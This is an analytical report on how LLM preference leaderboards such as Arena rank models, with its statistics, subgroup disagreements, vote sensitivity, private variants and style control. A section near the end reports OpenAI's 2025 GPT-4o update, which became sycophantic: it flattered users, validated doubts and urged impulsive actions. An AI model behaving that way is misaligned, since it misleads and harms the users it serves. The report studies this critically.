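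Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Despite the disagreement about lower ranks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small difference in preferences can move one of them several places.

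Groups can also be too small to rank. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo updates and 0.04 using Bradley-Terry fits. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that individuals' preferences differ dramatically from the aggregate, but such a large gap between two methods applied to the same votes suggests that there were too few votes. With about 59 prompts per user and 20 models, even users who all agreed would appear to have different rankings.

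### Preference reversals between languages

Khalaf and colleagues split Arena votes on 23 models by the language of the prompt. Their sample has 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. For each pair of models, they calculated the chance that two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, have opposite majorities. These are the five most disputed pairs, with the number of votes in each language:

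| Pair | Reversal rate | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4 | 47% | Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | 45% | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) |
| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) |
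| Qwen3 30B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) |

All of these models date from 2025, so the table says nothing about today's leaders.

The rates are less dramatic than they look. Each equals 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of the pair's votes that come from the groups on one side, so none can exceed 50%. For the first pair, q is 54/86, or 63%, which gives a rate of 47%. The rate also doesn't depend on how strongly either side prefers its model, so a group that splits 51 to 49 counts as much as one of the same size that splits 90 to 10.

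Most of the groups outside English are also tiny. If two models were equally good in every language, each group's majority would be equally likely to favor either model, and all three smaller groups would oppose the English majority about one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so the five most extreme could easily look like this by chance. For the first pair, the win rate in English would have to differ from the win rate in the other three languages combined by about 22 percentage points to be significant if it were the only pair tested, and by about 41 points after correcting for the search through all 253 pairs.

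### Robust lotteries

The maximal lottery, or unbeatable mix of models, is sensitive to small changes in the user population, as in the earlier example of English and Spanish speakers from Khalaf and colleagues. Every win there is 80% to 20%, a majority margin of 0.6. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle.

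If e is the share of English speakers, model 1's pooled margin over model 3 is 0.6 × (2e − 1), which changes sign at e = 0.5. Model 1 therefore gets all the weight whenever English speakers are the majority. This serves Spanish speakers badly, because they prefer model 3 to model 1 in 80% of comparisons.

A robust lottery maximises the worst result over a range of possible user mixes. The operator sets the range with a radius, ρ, which is the largest share of users that may move from one group to another. A radius of 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery. A radius of 1 allows any mix, including one in which everybody belongs to the worst-served group. Starting from 55% English, the example works out as follows:

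| Radius | English share | Weights of models 1, 2, 3 | Worst win rate of the mix | Worst win rate of model 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 45% to 65% | 95%, 5%, 0% | 49% | 47% |
| 1 | 0% to 100% | 67%, 33%, 0% | 40% | 20% |

With a radius of 1, English speakers who compare the mix with model 1 prefer model 1 only when the mix uses model 2. The margin is −0.6 × 1/3 = −0.2, a win rate of 40% for the mix. Spanish speakers who compare the mix with model 3 prefer the mix when it uses model 2 and model 3 when it uses model 1, so the margin is 0.6 × (1/3 − 2/3), which is also −0.2. Putting more weight on model 1 would lower the mix's margin among Spanish speakers, and putting less weight on it would lower the margin among English speakers.

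Model 2 gets a third of the weight even though both groups prefer model 1 to it. It is useful because it beats model 3 in both languages.

With a radius of 1, a linear program finds the weights that maximize the model mix's lowest average margin against any opponent in any group. A smaller radius allows infinitely many user mixes, but Khalaf and colleagues reduce these to a number of constraints proportional to the number of models times the number of groups. For a small radius ρ, the worst margin against an opponent is the average margin minus ρ times the gap between the margins in the most and least favourable groups. The operator can add other limits, such as a maximum average price.

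Khalaf and colleagues also give a formula for a radius that covers sampling error in the groups' shares. For their 37,109 Arena votes and four languages, the radius is about 0.024 at 95% confidence. Using a larger radius is a choice to protect minorities or guard against a change in the mix of users. The formula treats the win rates within each group as known, so it does not cover the noise in win rates for languages with fewer votes.

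On the Arena data, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a robust lottery with a radius of 1 divided the weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues computed the lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the other 20%. As the radius grew, the held-out win rate rose in the worst-served language and fell slightly in the best-served ones. The gap between training and held-out win rates also shrank, from about 6 percentage points to 2. Part of the benefit may therefore come from spreading the risk of a noisy choice, which would help even if voters in different languages agreed.

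A company that knows the language of each request can do better by choosing a model or mix separately for each language. In the example, English speakers would get model 1 and Spanish speakers would get an equal mix of all three, and no model would beat the choice made for each group among that group's users. A robust lottery makes more sense when the company can't tell which group a user belongs to.

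### Portfolios of rankings

An operator could publish several rankings instead of one mix of models. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues tested this idea in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), using 89,193 decisive Arena votes that covered 52 models from 2024 and 2025 and 116 languages. They fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to every language, language family, task and combination of these with at least 50 votes, which gave 388 rankings in addition to the global one.

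Language appeared to affect rankings much more than task did. Rankings for a single language or language family gave the actual winners higher probabilities than the global ranking did, and the models' scores in these rankings were up to two orders of magnitude more spread out. For example, Grok 4 ranked third overall but last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Rankings by task alone were similar to the global ranking.

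However, Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. A ranking of 52 models has 51 free scores, so a ranking fitted to 50 votes can match almost all of them without predicting new ones. Many language groups are small, while the task groups are large, so the same pattern could appear even if language made no difference. Random groups and groups by hour of voting showed less spread, but that comparison is informative only if those groups were as small as the language groups. It is therefore unclear how much of the disagreement is due to language.

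They also report that opposite votes on the same pair of models cancel out 72% of the decisive votes. But close contests produce this much cancellation even when no groups disagree. When a model wins 55% of its comparisons with another, 90% of the pair's votes cancel out, and when it wins 70%, 60% do. In the running example, with equal votes per pair, the figure would be 77%. They also say that a 50-point lead means a 53% win rate, but on the Elo scale it means 57%.

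They propose a portfolio, a small set of rankings chosen so that at least one predicts each vote well. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the losing model a probability of winning no higher than a set threshold. Five rankings together covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. With the threshold at 35%, the five were for Thai, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic programming and Romanian specialist knowledge.

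The 96% coverage is not evidence that voters fall into five types. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings places the winner above the loser, and nobody has to say beforehand which ranking applies to which voter. Five random orders with widely spaced scores would cover about 97% of votes, because each has an even chance of getting a vote right (1 − 1/2⁵ ≈ 0.97). A ranking and its reverse would alone cover all of them.

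Moondra and colleagues also chose portfolios of models, and report that their portfolio of six satisfies about twice as many votes as the top six models in the global ranking. Each voter saw only two models, so the researchers had to infer what the voter would think of the others from the same rankings.

Separate rankings could still be useful if the operator fixes the groups in advance, tests them on new votes and has enough data. Some languages have enough data. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive French-language votes from the arena Compar:IA, covering 116 models. That is more votes than Moondra and colleagues had for all languages together.

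### Leaderboards that represent minorities

Many users try only the first few models on a list. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can leave a large minority without a good option. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Bradley-Terry gives the majority's order, so the top three are the models that the minority likes least.

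The operator can't detect this problem from the win-rate matrix. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with the same win rates, in which every user's favourite is a, b or c, so the same top three would suit that population perfectly. Any method that uses only pooled win rates, including maximal lotteries and ranked pairs, must give the same result for both populations. To tell them apart, the operator needs several votes from the same user.

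Haghtalab and colleagues require a ranking to be locally stable, meaning that for every k, no model outside the top k is preferred to all of the top k by more than 1/k of users. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which exceeds the limit of one third. Moving f up to third place fixes this. The rule doesn't require f to be any higher, because the limit for the top two is one half. A minority of 30% would be entitled to a place in the top four, but not in the top three.

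The first of the three proposed algorithms chooses a set of k models in rounds. In each round, it adds a small group of models that suits many of the users who are still unsatisfied, then sets aside the newly satisfied users. The second algorithm turns this into a ranking by choosing sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and listing their members in that order. The third adds one model per round.

The first algorithm guarantees only that the share of users who prefer an outside model is at most about 16/k. This guarantee is meaningless for any set of 16 or fewer models, since no share can exceed 100%. The second algorithm's limit is about four times as high, and the third has no strong guarantee. The support for using these algorithms on a normal leaderboard therefore comes from simulations.

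Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models in the 2025 Arena release and the 20 largest categories of prompts. They gave each simulated user a randomly altered version of one category's Bradley-Terry ranking. When users' rankings stayed close to their category's, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking broke the stability rule for the top four and the top five. With more variation, it broke the rule only for the top five, and with the most variation, it didn't break the rule at all. Both ranking algorithms were stable in every case.

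The violation appears to come from a single model, the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranked sixth overall but first in categories that account for 30% of the simulated users. That share is above the limits for the top four and top five but below the limit for the top three. The final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, so the users whom the ranking supposedly left out could still find a model closely related to their favourite at the top. Local stability measures how many users would prefer another model, but not how much they would gain from it.

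The algorithms also need more comparisons from each user than an open leaderboard usually gets. In one simulated run, the second algorithm used a median of 24 comparisons per user from 39,080 users, and the third used a median of five from 74,150 users. In the older Arena data that Gârbacea and colleagues used, only 115 of 13,383 users had cast at least 25 votes. Each algorithm must also choose which pairs users compare, based on earlier answers. A paid panel would be a more realistic setting than a public website.

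### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking is easier to read and remember than 20 separate ones, and it uses all the votes. A ranking based only on Chinese prompts, which supplied 7% of the votes in the sample that Khalaf and colleagues used, would have margins of error nearly four times as wide. A margin of 10 Elo points would become 38, more than the 34 points between the first and fifteenth models on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard.

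The choice of groups is also arbitrary. Analyses of the same Arena release have used four groups, 53 categories and 388 overlapping subsets, and the votes do not show which division is right. Having more groups also gives developers more chances to find one in which their model leads. If ten equally good models competed in 53 categories, each would come first in about five by luck. Protecting some groups does not protect the rest, so a lottery that protects Polish speakers may still serve older users badly.

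Groups can also rank models differently because they see different answers, even if they judge them by the same standard. If a model writes poor Arabic, Arabic speakers will rank it low, and English speakers who could read those answers would probably agree. A separate ranking is still useful to Arabic speakers, but the groups have no conflict of values for a voting rule to settle.

Splitting a ranking by user group is useful mainly when it would change which model someone chooses. If the same model leads in every large group, a single ranking is justified for first place, even if the order below it varies. If the leader differs between groups that the operator named in advance, and the difference persists in new votes, the operator should publish the group rankings beside the overall one, with partial pooling for the smaller groups. If there are too few votes to tell, a single ranking is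 the better default, provided the operator states which languages and tasks the votes came from.

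## Other causes of an unreliable ranking

A model can move up or down a leaderboard even when users agree and their votes contain no cycle. Its lead may be smaller than the noise in the votes, or its developer may have tested many versions and released the one with the luckiest score. Cycle-tolerant methods such as Nash averaging and ranked pairs do not fix these problems, because they start from the same win rates as a Bradley-Terry fit. An operator should rule out these simpler causes before changing the ranking method.

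### Few votes and close scores

A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely the votes determine a score. If an operator repeatedly collected new sets of votes, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would give. Until July 2025, Arena calculated its intervals by resampling the votes and refitting the scores many times. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many votes.

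Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the model's place in the sorted list of scores. The rank spread, as Arena defines it, runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's interval. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above its lower end. In mid-November 2026, the top of the Arena text board looked like this:

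| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,516 to 1,536 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 1,517 to 1,527 | 1 to 3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 1,505 to 1,517 | 1 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 1,501 to 1,513 | 3 to 10 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's worst rank is third because only Argon and Muse Wonder have intervals that reach above 1,516. Opus 5.5 can't rank above third because both Gemini intervals lie entirely above 1,513.

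Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which produces too many ties. By that rule Carbon and Opus 5.5 are tied because both rank spreads include third place, yet their score intervals do not overlap. Overlapping score intervals do not prove a tie either. Carbon's interval overlaps Muse Wonder's, but Carbon leads by 15 points, and if the errors in the two scores are roughly independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points. The lead is therefore statistically significant. To compare two models, an operator should calculate the interval for the difference between their scores.

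Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon is well within the noise. The lead implies that Carbon would win 50.6% of the time, and it would take about 47,000 direct comparisons to have an 80% chance of confirming such a small advantage.

Models with few votes are also more likely to reach the top by luck. A small Arena board from December 2025 had 52,096 votes on 178 models, or about 585 per model, since each vote compares two models. The first-placed model had 179 votes. Its score had a margin of ±47 points, and its rank spread was 1 to 38. Eight of the top ten models had fewer votes than average.

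Confidence intervals account only for sampling noise. They would be about 30% wider if they allowed for the extra variation that Bakshi and colleagues found in older Arena votes. A narrow interval also doesn't rule out a cycle. With 10,000 votes per pair in the running example, A's 47-point lead over C would have a margin of error of about 6 points, even though C beats A in direct comparisons.

### A handful of influential votes

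The order of two close models can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. Trying every set is impractical, since 57,477 votes already form 1.65 billion pairs of votes. Their method uses a shortcut:

1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores and take the leader and its closest rival.
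2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote were missing.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a set limit such as 1% of the data.
4. Refit the scores and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, try the next closest rival.

The estimate in step 2 is larger for surprising results. When a model with a 90% chance of winning loses, the loss affects its score nine times as much as a win over the same opponent would. Step 4 refits the model exactly, so any reversal it finds is real. But the shortcut can miss some sets of votes, so finding no reversal doesn't prove that the ranking is stable. A check of 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

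These removals were enough to change the top model:

| Votes | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena moved one preview version of GPT-4 Turbo above another. In those votes, the version that moved up had lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. MT-Bench also has only six models, so wider gaps between them could contribute to its stability.

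The Chatbot Arena result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two GPT-4 Turbo previews are almost equally good. In November 2026 Arena still rated both at 1,313 ± 4, after more than 90,000 votes each, so there was no good reason to rely on their order. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they used ranks based on confidence intervals, they had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change the group in first place.

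The percentages also depend on how many irrelevant votes the dataset contains. By the same approximation, and ignoring Arena's reweighting, removing about 50 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins over close rivals would erase its 4-point lead. Those wins are 0.0005% of all votes on the text board but more than 1% of Carbon's own, so an operator should report both figures.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the check to votes that someone adds or reverses. Reversing three votes changed the leader in the same Chatbot Arena data. When they removed votes instead, their search found a set of five that changed the leader, while the earlier search had found a set of two. On WebDev Arena, their search found a set of 179 and the earlier one a set of 18. Because a search can miss a smaller set, any such count is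 only an upper limit on the number of votes needed. They also tried a stricter criterion, which requires the lower-ranked model's interval to end up entirely above its rival's. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average.

A ranking can pass this check even when the votes contain a cycle. In the running example with 100 votes per pair, C takes first place only after the operator removes 21 of A's wins over C, or 7% of all the votes. The ranking is therefore more stable than MT-Bench's, although it contradicts two of the three majorities. Nash averaging would be more sensitive here, because removing 11 of C's wins over A gives A the majority, which ends the three-way tie and leaves A alone in first place.

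### Private variants and unequal access

A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score will tend to publish one inflated by luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical variants with about 1,100 votes each, enough for a margin of error of ±21 points on Arena's December 2025 board. On average, the highest of the 27 scores would be about 21 points too high.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the month before the release of Llama 4. The study covers two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

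Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI.

Such data can be valuable to a developer. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain may be smaller elsewhere because Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena. The experiment also did not measure the model's rank on the live leaderboard.

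The third problem was the removal of models. Arena had officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had stopped appearing in battles. Of the models removed without announcement, 64% were open-weight or open-source. Removing a model can reorder the others because its battles help link their scores. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the old Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places.

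In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised changes but disputed several of the researchers' claims. It argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" because new votes keep arriving after a model's release. This is correct for the part of the error that comes from luck. If the 21-point error came from 1,100 early votes, and the developer's model then collected 20,000 more, the error would shrink to about one point.

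Private testing also lets a developer choose the variant that Arena's voters like best. If the variants really differ, that advantage will last even when fresh votes come in. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first public reply ignored this incentive to tune models for the leaderboard. Such tuning may make a model better for everyone, or only better at pleasing Arena's visitors, and Arena votes alone can't show which.

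The policy that Arena last updated in April 2026 meets some of the five recommendations by Singh and colleagues:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer, who may withdraw a variant |
| Limit the number of private variants | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
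| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List every retired model publicly | Adopted |

Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. If a developer tested a model privately first, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But only 20% of battles have to be between public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model. Arena shares the conversations from those battles with the model's developer.

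A reader can check for lucky selection by comparing a model's preliminary score with its score from votes cast after release. Nash averaging protects against copies, but it would not help here because the rejected variants never appear on the leaderboard.

### Length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or well formatted. Surge AI, which sells human data for training and testing models, describes a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard. When asked the time, the model replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer. Surge also reviewed 500 leaderboard votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Two people choosing at random would disagree about half the time, so this result would be damning if the votes were a random sample. However, Surge has a commercial interest in the comparison, and different reviewers might have agreed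 with more of the voters.

Style control, the Bradley-Terry fit with extra terms for features such as length, can estimate the effect of length because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons when A's answer is longer and in 50% when it is shorter. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0, so the fit gives A a lead of 0.42 and the longer answer a bonus of 0.42. If A's answer is longer 80% of the time, its overall win rate is 66%, a lead of 115 Elo points. Style control reduces the lead to 74 points, which is what A would have if the answers were equally long.

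The adjustment can move a model by dozens of places. These are the ranks of four models on an Arena board without style control from late October 2026 and on the default board, which uses it, from mid-November:

| Model | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12th | 5th |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 11th | 31st |
| Amazon Nova, experimental version | 53rd | 120th |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 125th | 91st |

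A few models joined between the two dates, but that would explain only a small part of these changes.

The style-controlled ranking isn't necessarily fairer. Some answers are longer because they are more complete, and in those cases the adjustment removes credit for real quality. Style control also leaves in place any effect that Arena doesn't measure, such as a confident tone, and it can't correct votes for factually wrong answers. The effect of style also varies between tasks. In August 2025, Arena went back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit for its search board after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

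If a model's rank changes a lot with style control, the operator should publish both ranks.

### The choice of algorithm

Different rating algorithms can also produce different rankings from the same votes. *Ranking Unraveled* compares Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method on votes from Chatbot Arena and on a second set collected for the study. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is and changing uncertain ratings faster. The Markov chain method ranks models by how much time an imaginary walker spends on each as it moves from model to model, usually towards the winners.

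Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* reports on a study that compared ranking methods including Glicko, Bradley-Terry, Elo and the Markov chain. The study tested how well each ranking matched win rates in held-out votes, how much it changed with the algorithm's settings, and whether it kept model A above model C whenever A beat B and B beat C. Glicko gave the most consistent results, especially when some models had many more comparisons than others. Bradley-Terry was accurate when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and it has no settings to tune. Elo and the Markov chain depended heavily on their settings.

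These results are a good reason to avoid sequential Elo, but a weaker reason to replace Bradley-Terry with Glicko. Glicko's main advantage is that it accounts for uncertainty about new models, and a Bradley-Terry leaderboard can show that uncertainty with confidence intervals. The third check also assumes that a consistent order exists, and every ranking fails it in the running example.

Another choice is how to treat ties. Arena counts each tie as half a win. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead tested two standard statistical models that predict ties directly, and both had errors of more than 10% on ties in Arena data. Letting the tendency to tie vary between chatbots reduced the errors about a hundredfold.

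Predicting ties better doesn't necessarily change the ranking. When Arena leaves ties out of the mid-November board, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rises from 1,526 to 1,550, and its lead over the tenth-ranked model grows from 29 to 36 points, but the top eight models stay in the same order. Ties pull win rates towards 50%, so removing them mainly widens the gaps between scores.

One way to check whether a ranking depends on the choice of algorithm is to compute it with several. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that build data dashboards, ranked eight models from 3,325 verdicts by a judge model and got the same order with Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's model and average win rates. Leaving out one topic at a time moved no model by more than two places.

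Agreement between those three methods is weak evidence about cycles, since each reduces a model's results to one number. In the running example with equal votes per pair, all three rank the models A, C, B. The check is more informative if it includes a method that uses the majority result for each pair, such as ranked pairs, which gives A, B, C.

### Matching symptoms to tests

Some symptoms have more than one possible cause, so it makes sense to start with the tests for noise and biased votes. The last column shows whether a cycle-tolerant method would help.

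| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Cycle-tolerant method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close models swap places from week to week | Too few votes | Interval for the difference between their scores | No help; collect more votes |
| A few removed votes change the leader | Near-tie | Remove influential votes and refit | No help; may be more sensitive |
| A new model's score falls after release | Lucky choice among private variants | Refit with votes cast after release | No help |
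| A model does well on Arena but poorly elsewhere | Tuning to Arena's prompts and voters | New prompts and different judges | No help |
| A rank changes with style control | Taste for length or formatting | Fit with and without style terms | No help |
| The order changes when someone shuffles the votes | Sequential updates | Batch Bradley-Terry fit | Not needed |
| Different languages have different leaders | Different preferences or uneven quality | Separate rankings, checked on new votes | No help if it uses only pooled votes |
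| Removing one model reorders the others | Sparse votes, misfit or a cycle | Repeat on resampled votes, then test for cycles | Helps if the model is a copy or loses to the leading mix |
| The order depends on how many votes each pair has | Misfit or a cycle | Give every pair equal weight | Helps if every pair has enough votes |
| A lower-ranked model keeps beating a higher-ranked one | Misfit or a cycle | Bootstrap test, then a check of each majority | Helps |

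## Reporting a claim of progress in alignment

Suppose a developer reports that users prefer a new version of a model to the last one, and concludes that the new version is better aligned. The developer is assuming that beating the last version is progress, and that people prefer honest and safe answers. Either assumption can be false even if the win rate is accurate.

### When every release beats the last

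The running example could also describe three releases of one model. Version 2 beats version 1 in 60% of comparisons, version 3 beats version 2 in 70%, and version 1 beats version 3 in 55%. A developer who tests each release only against its predecessor would announce two improvements without learning that users prefer version 1 to version 3.

Adding up the improvements makes the error larger. The developer could report 218 Elo points of progress over two releases, although version 3 is 35 points behind version 1 in the direct comparison.

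This can happen when each release fixes one fault and introduces another. Suppose judges prefer whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, and the versions compare like this:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Version 3 | Version 2 | Version 1 |
| Brevity | Version 2 | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| Accuracy | Version 1 | Version 3 | Version 2 |

Version 2 is warmer than version 1 and gives shorter answers, but it is less accurate. Version 3 is warmer still and recovers some of the accuracy, so it beats version 2 despite its longer answers. However, it is still less accurate than version 1, and its answers are longer. Someone who compared version 3 only with version 2 would have recorded a gain in accuracy.

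A full cycle between releases is probably uncommon, since the Arena votes examined earlier showed only a small misfit and no reliable cycle of three models. Exaggerated gains are more likely. In those votes, the head-to-head gap between two versions of one model was 1.37 times the gap implied by their ratings. If the same ratio applied to a developer whose last five releases each beat their predecessor in 55% of comparisons, the gains would total 174 Elo points head to head but only 127 on the leaderboard's scale.

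No statistical test can find either problem in a chain of successive comparisons, because a chain contains no loop. The developer has to compare the newest version directly with an older one.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

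OpenAI had run automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, informal checks by expert staff, and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to check their impression. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

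OpenAI published no win rate and no number of users, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the preference was. The A/B test was also not independent of the training, because the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also among the measures in the test. If such ratings favour agreeable answers, training on them makes the model more agreeable, and this change then appears as an improvement in the test.

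OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, so how much of the problem came from user ratings is unknown.

A slight preference for flattery can have a large effect after training. In the standard formula that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives answer y a probability proportional to

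π(y) × e^(β × r(y)),

where π(y) is the answer's probability before this stage of training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and users choose the flattering one in 55% of comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, its reward is 0.2 higher. With β = 10, the trained model then gives the flattering answer about 7.4 times as often as the other, or 88% of the time. OpenAI combined several rewards, so this illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate what happened to GPT-4o.

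A win rate can also hide where the preference comes from. Suppose users say something false in 10% of prompts, and the new version agrees with these false statements while the old one corrects them. If users prefer the new version in 80% of those comparisons and in 50% of the rest, its overall win rate is 53%. The developer would see a small improvement that came entirely from agreeing with users' false statements.

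When users judge an answer also matters. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users who enjoy agreement today may think less of it after acting on bad advice. A survey some weeks later might have given a different result from a vote on a single answer, though OpenAI has not published such a survey.

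Halpern and colleagues define alignment as acting in line with human intentions, preferences and normative constraints, which is broader than giving people what they want. A vote on one answer measures only the voter's preferences. Such votes are good evidence that people find a model's answers more pleasant or useful, but weaker evidence that the model is more honest, because users often cannot tell whether an answer is true.

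After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when preference results from A/B tests are good.

### A score from a different model

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for public download on 5 April 2025. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised Maverick's performance for its cost and, in the same sentence, gave an LMArena Elo score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" that was not available for download.

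Three days later, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable model to the leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the chat version ranked second, or fifth with style control, and the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

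Style control moved the chat version down only three places, so the tuning probably changed more than the features that style control measures. The downloadable model's 32nd place does not show that it was poor. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put that model ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of standard tests, and The Decoder noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ranked low on LMArena.

Meta had not broken an explicit rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But readers had no warning that the score did not apply to the model they could download. A later independent survey, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), treats the score as a marketing claim and separates it from the results in Meta's technical documentation.

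The same substitution could make an alignment claim misleading, although Meta did not offer the score as evidence of alignment. A developer might report a win rate from a variant tuned to please voters and safety results from a more cautious variant. Both figures would be accurate, but no single model would have achieved both.

### What the two companies left out

To check a preference result, a reader needs to know which model the developer tested, against what, who judged, on which prompts and with how much uncertainty. Neither company's account contains all of this:

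| | Meta on Llama 4 Maverick | OpenAI on the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 1,417 on the Elo scale | Users seemed to like it |
| Model tested | Chat version, not for download | The update itself |
| Opponents | Not listed | Not named |
| Judges | LMArena's visitors | A small number of ChatGPT users |
| Prompts | Not described | Not described |
| Number of votes or users | Not given | Not given |
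| Margin of error | Not given | Not given |

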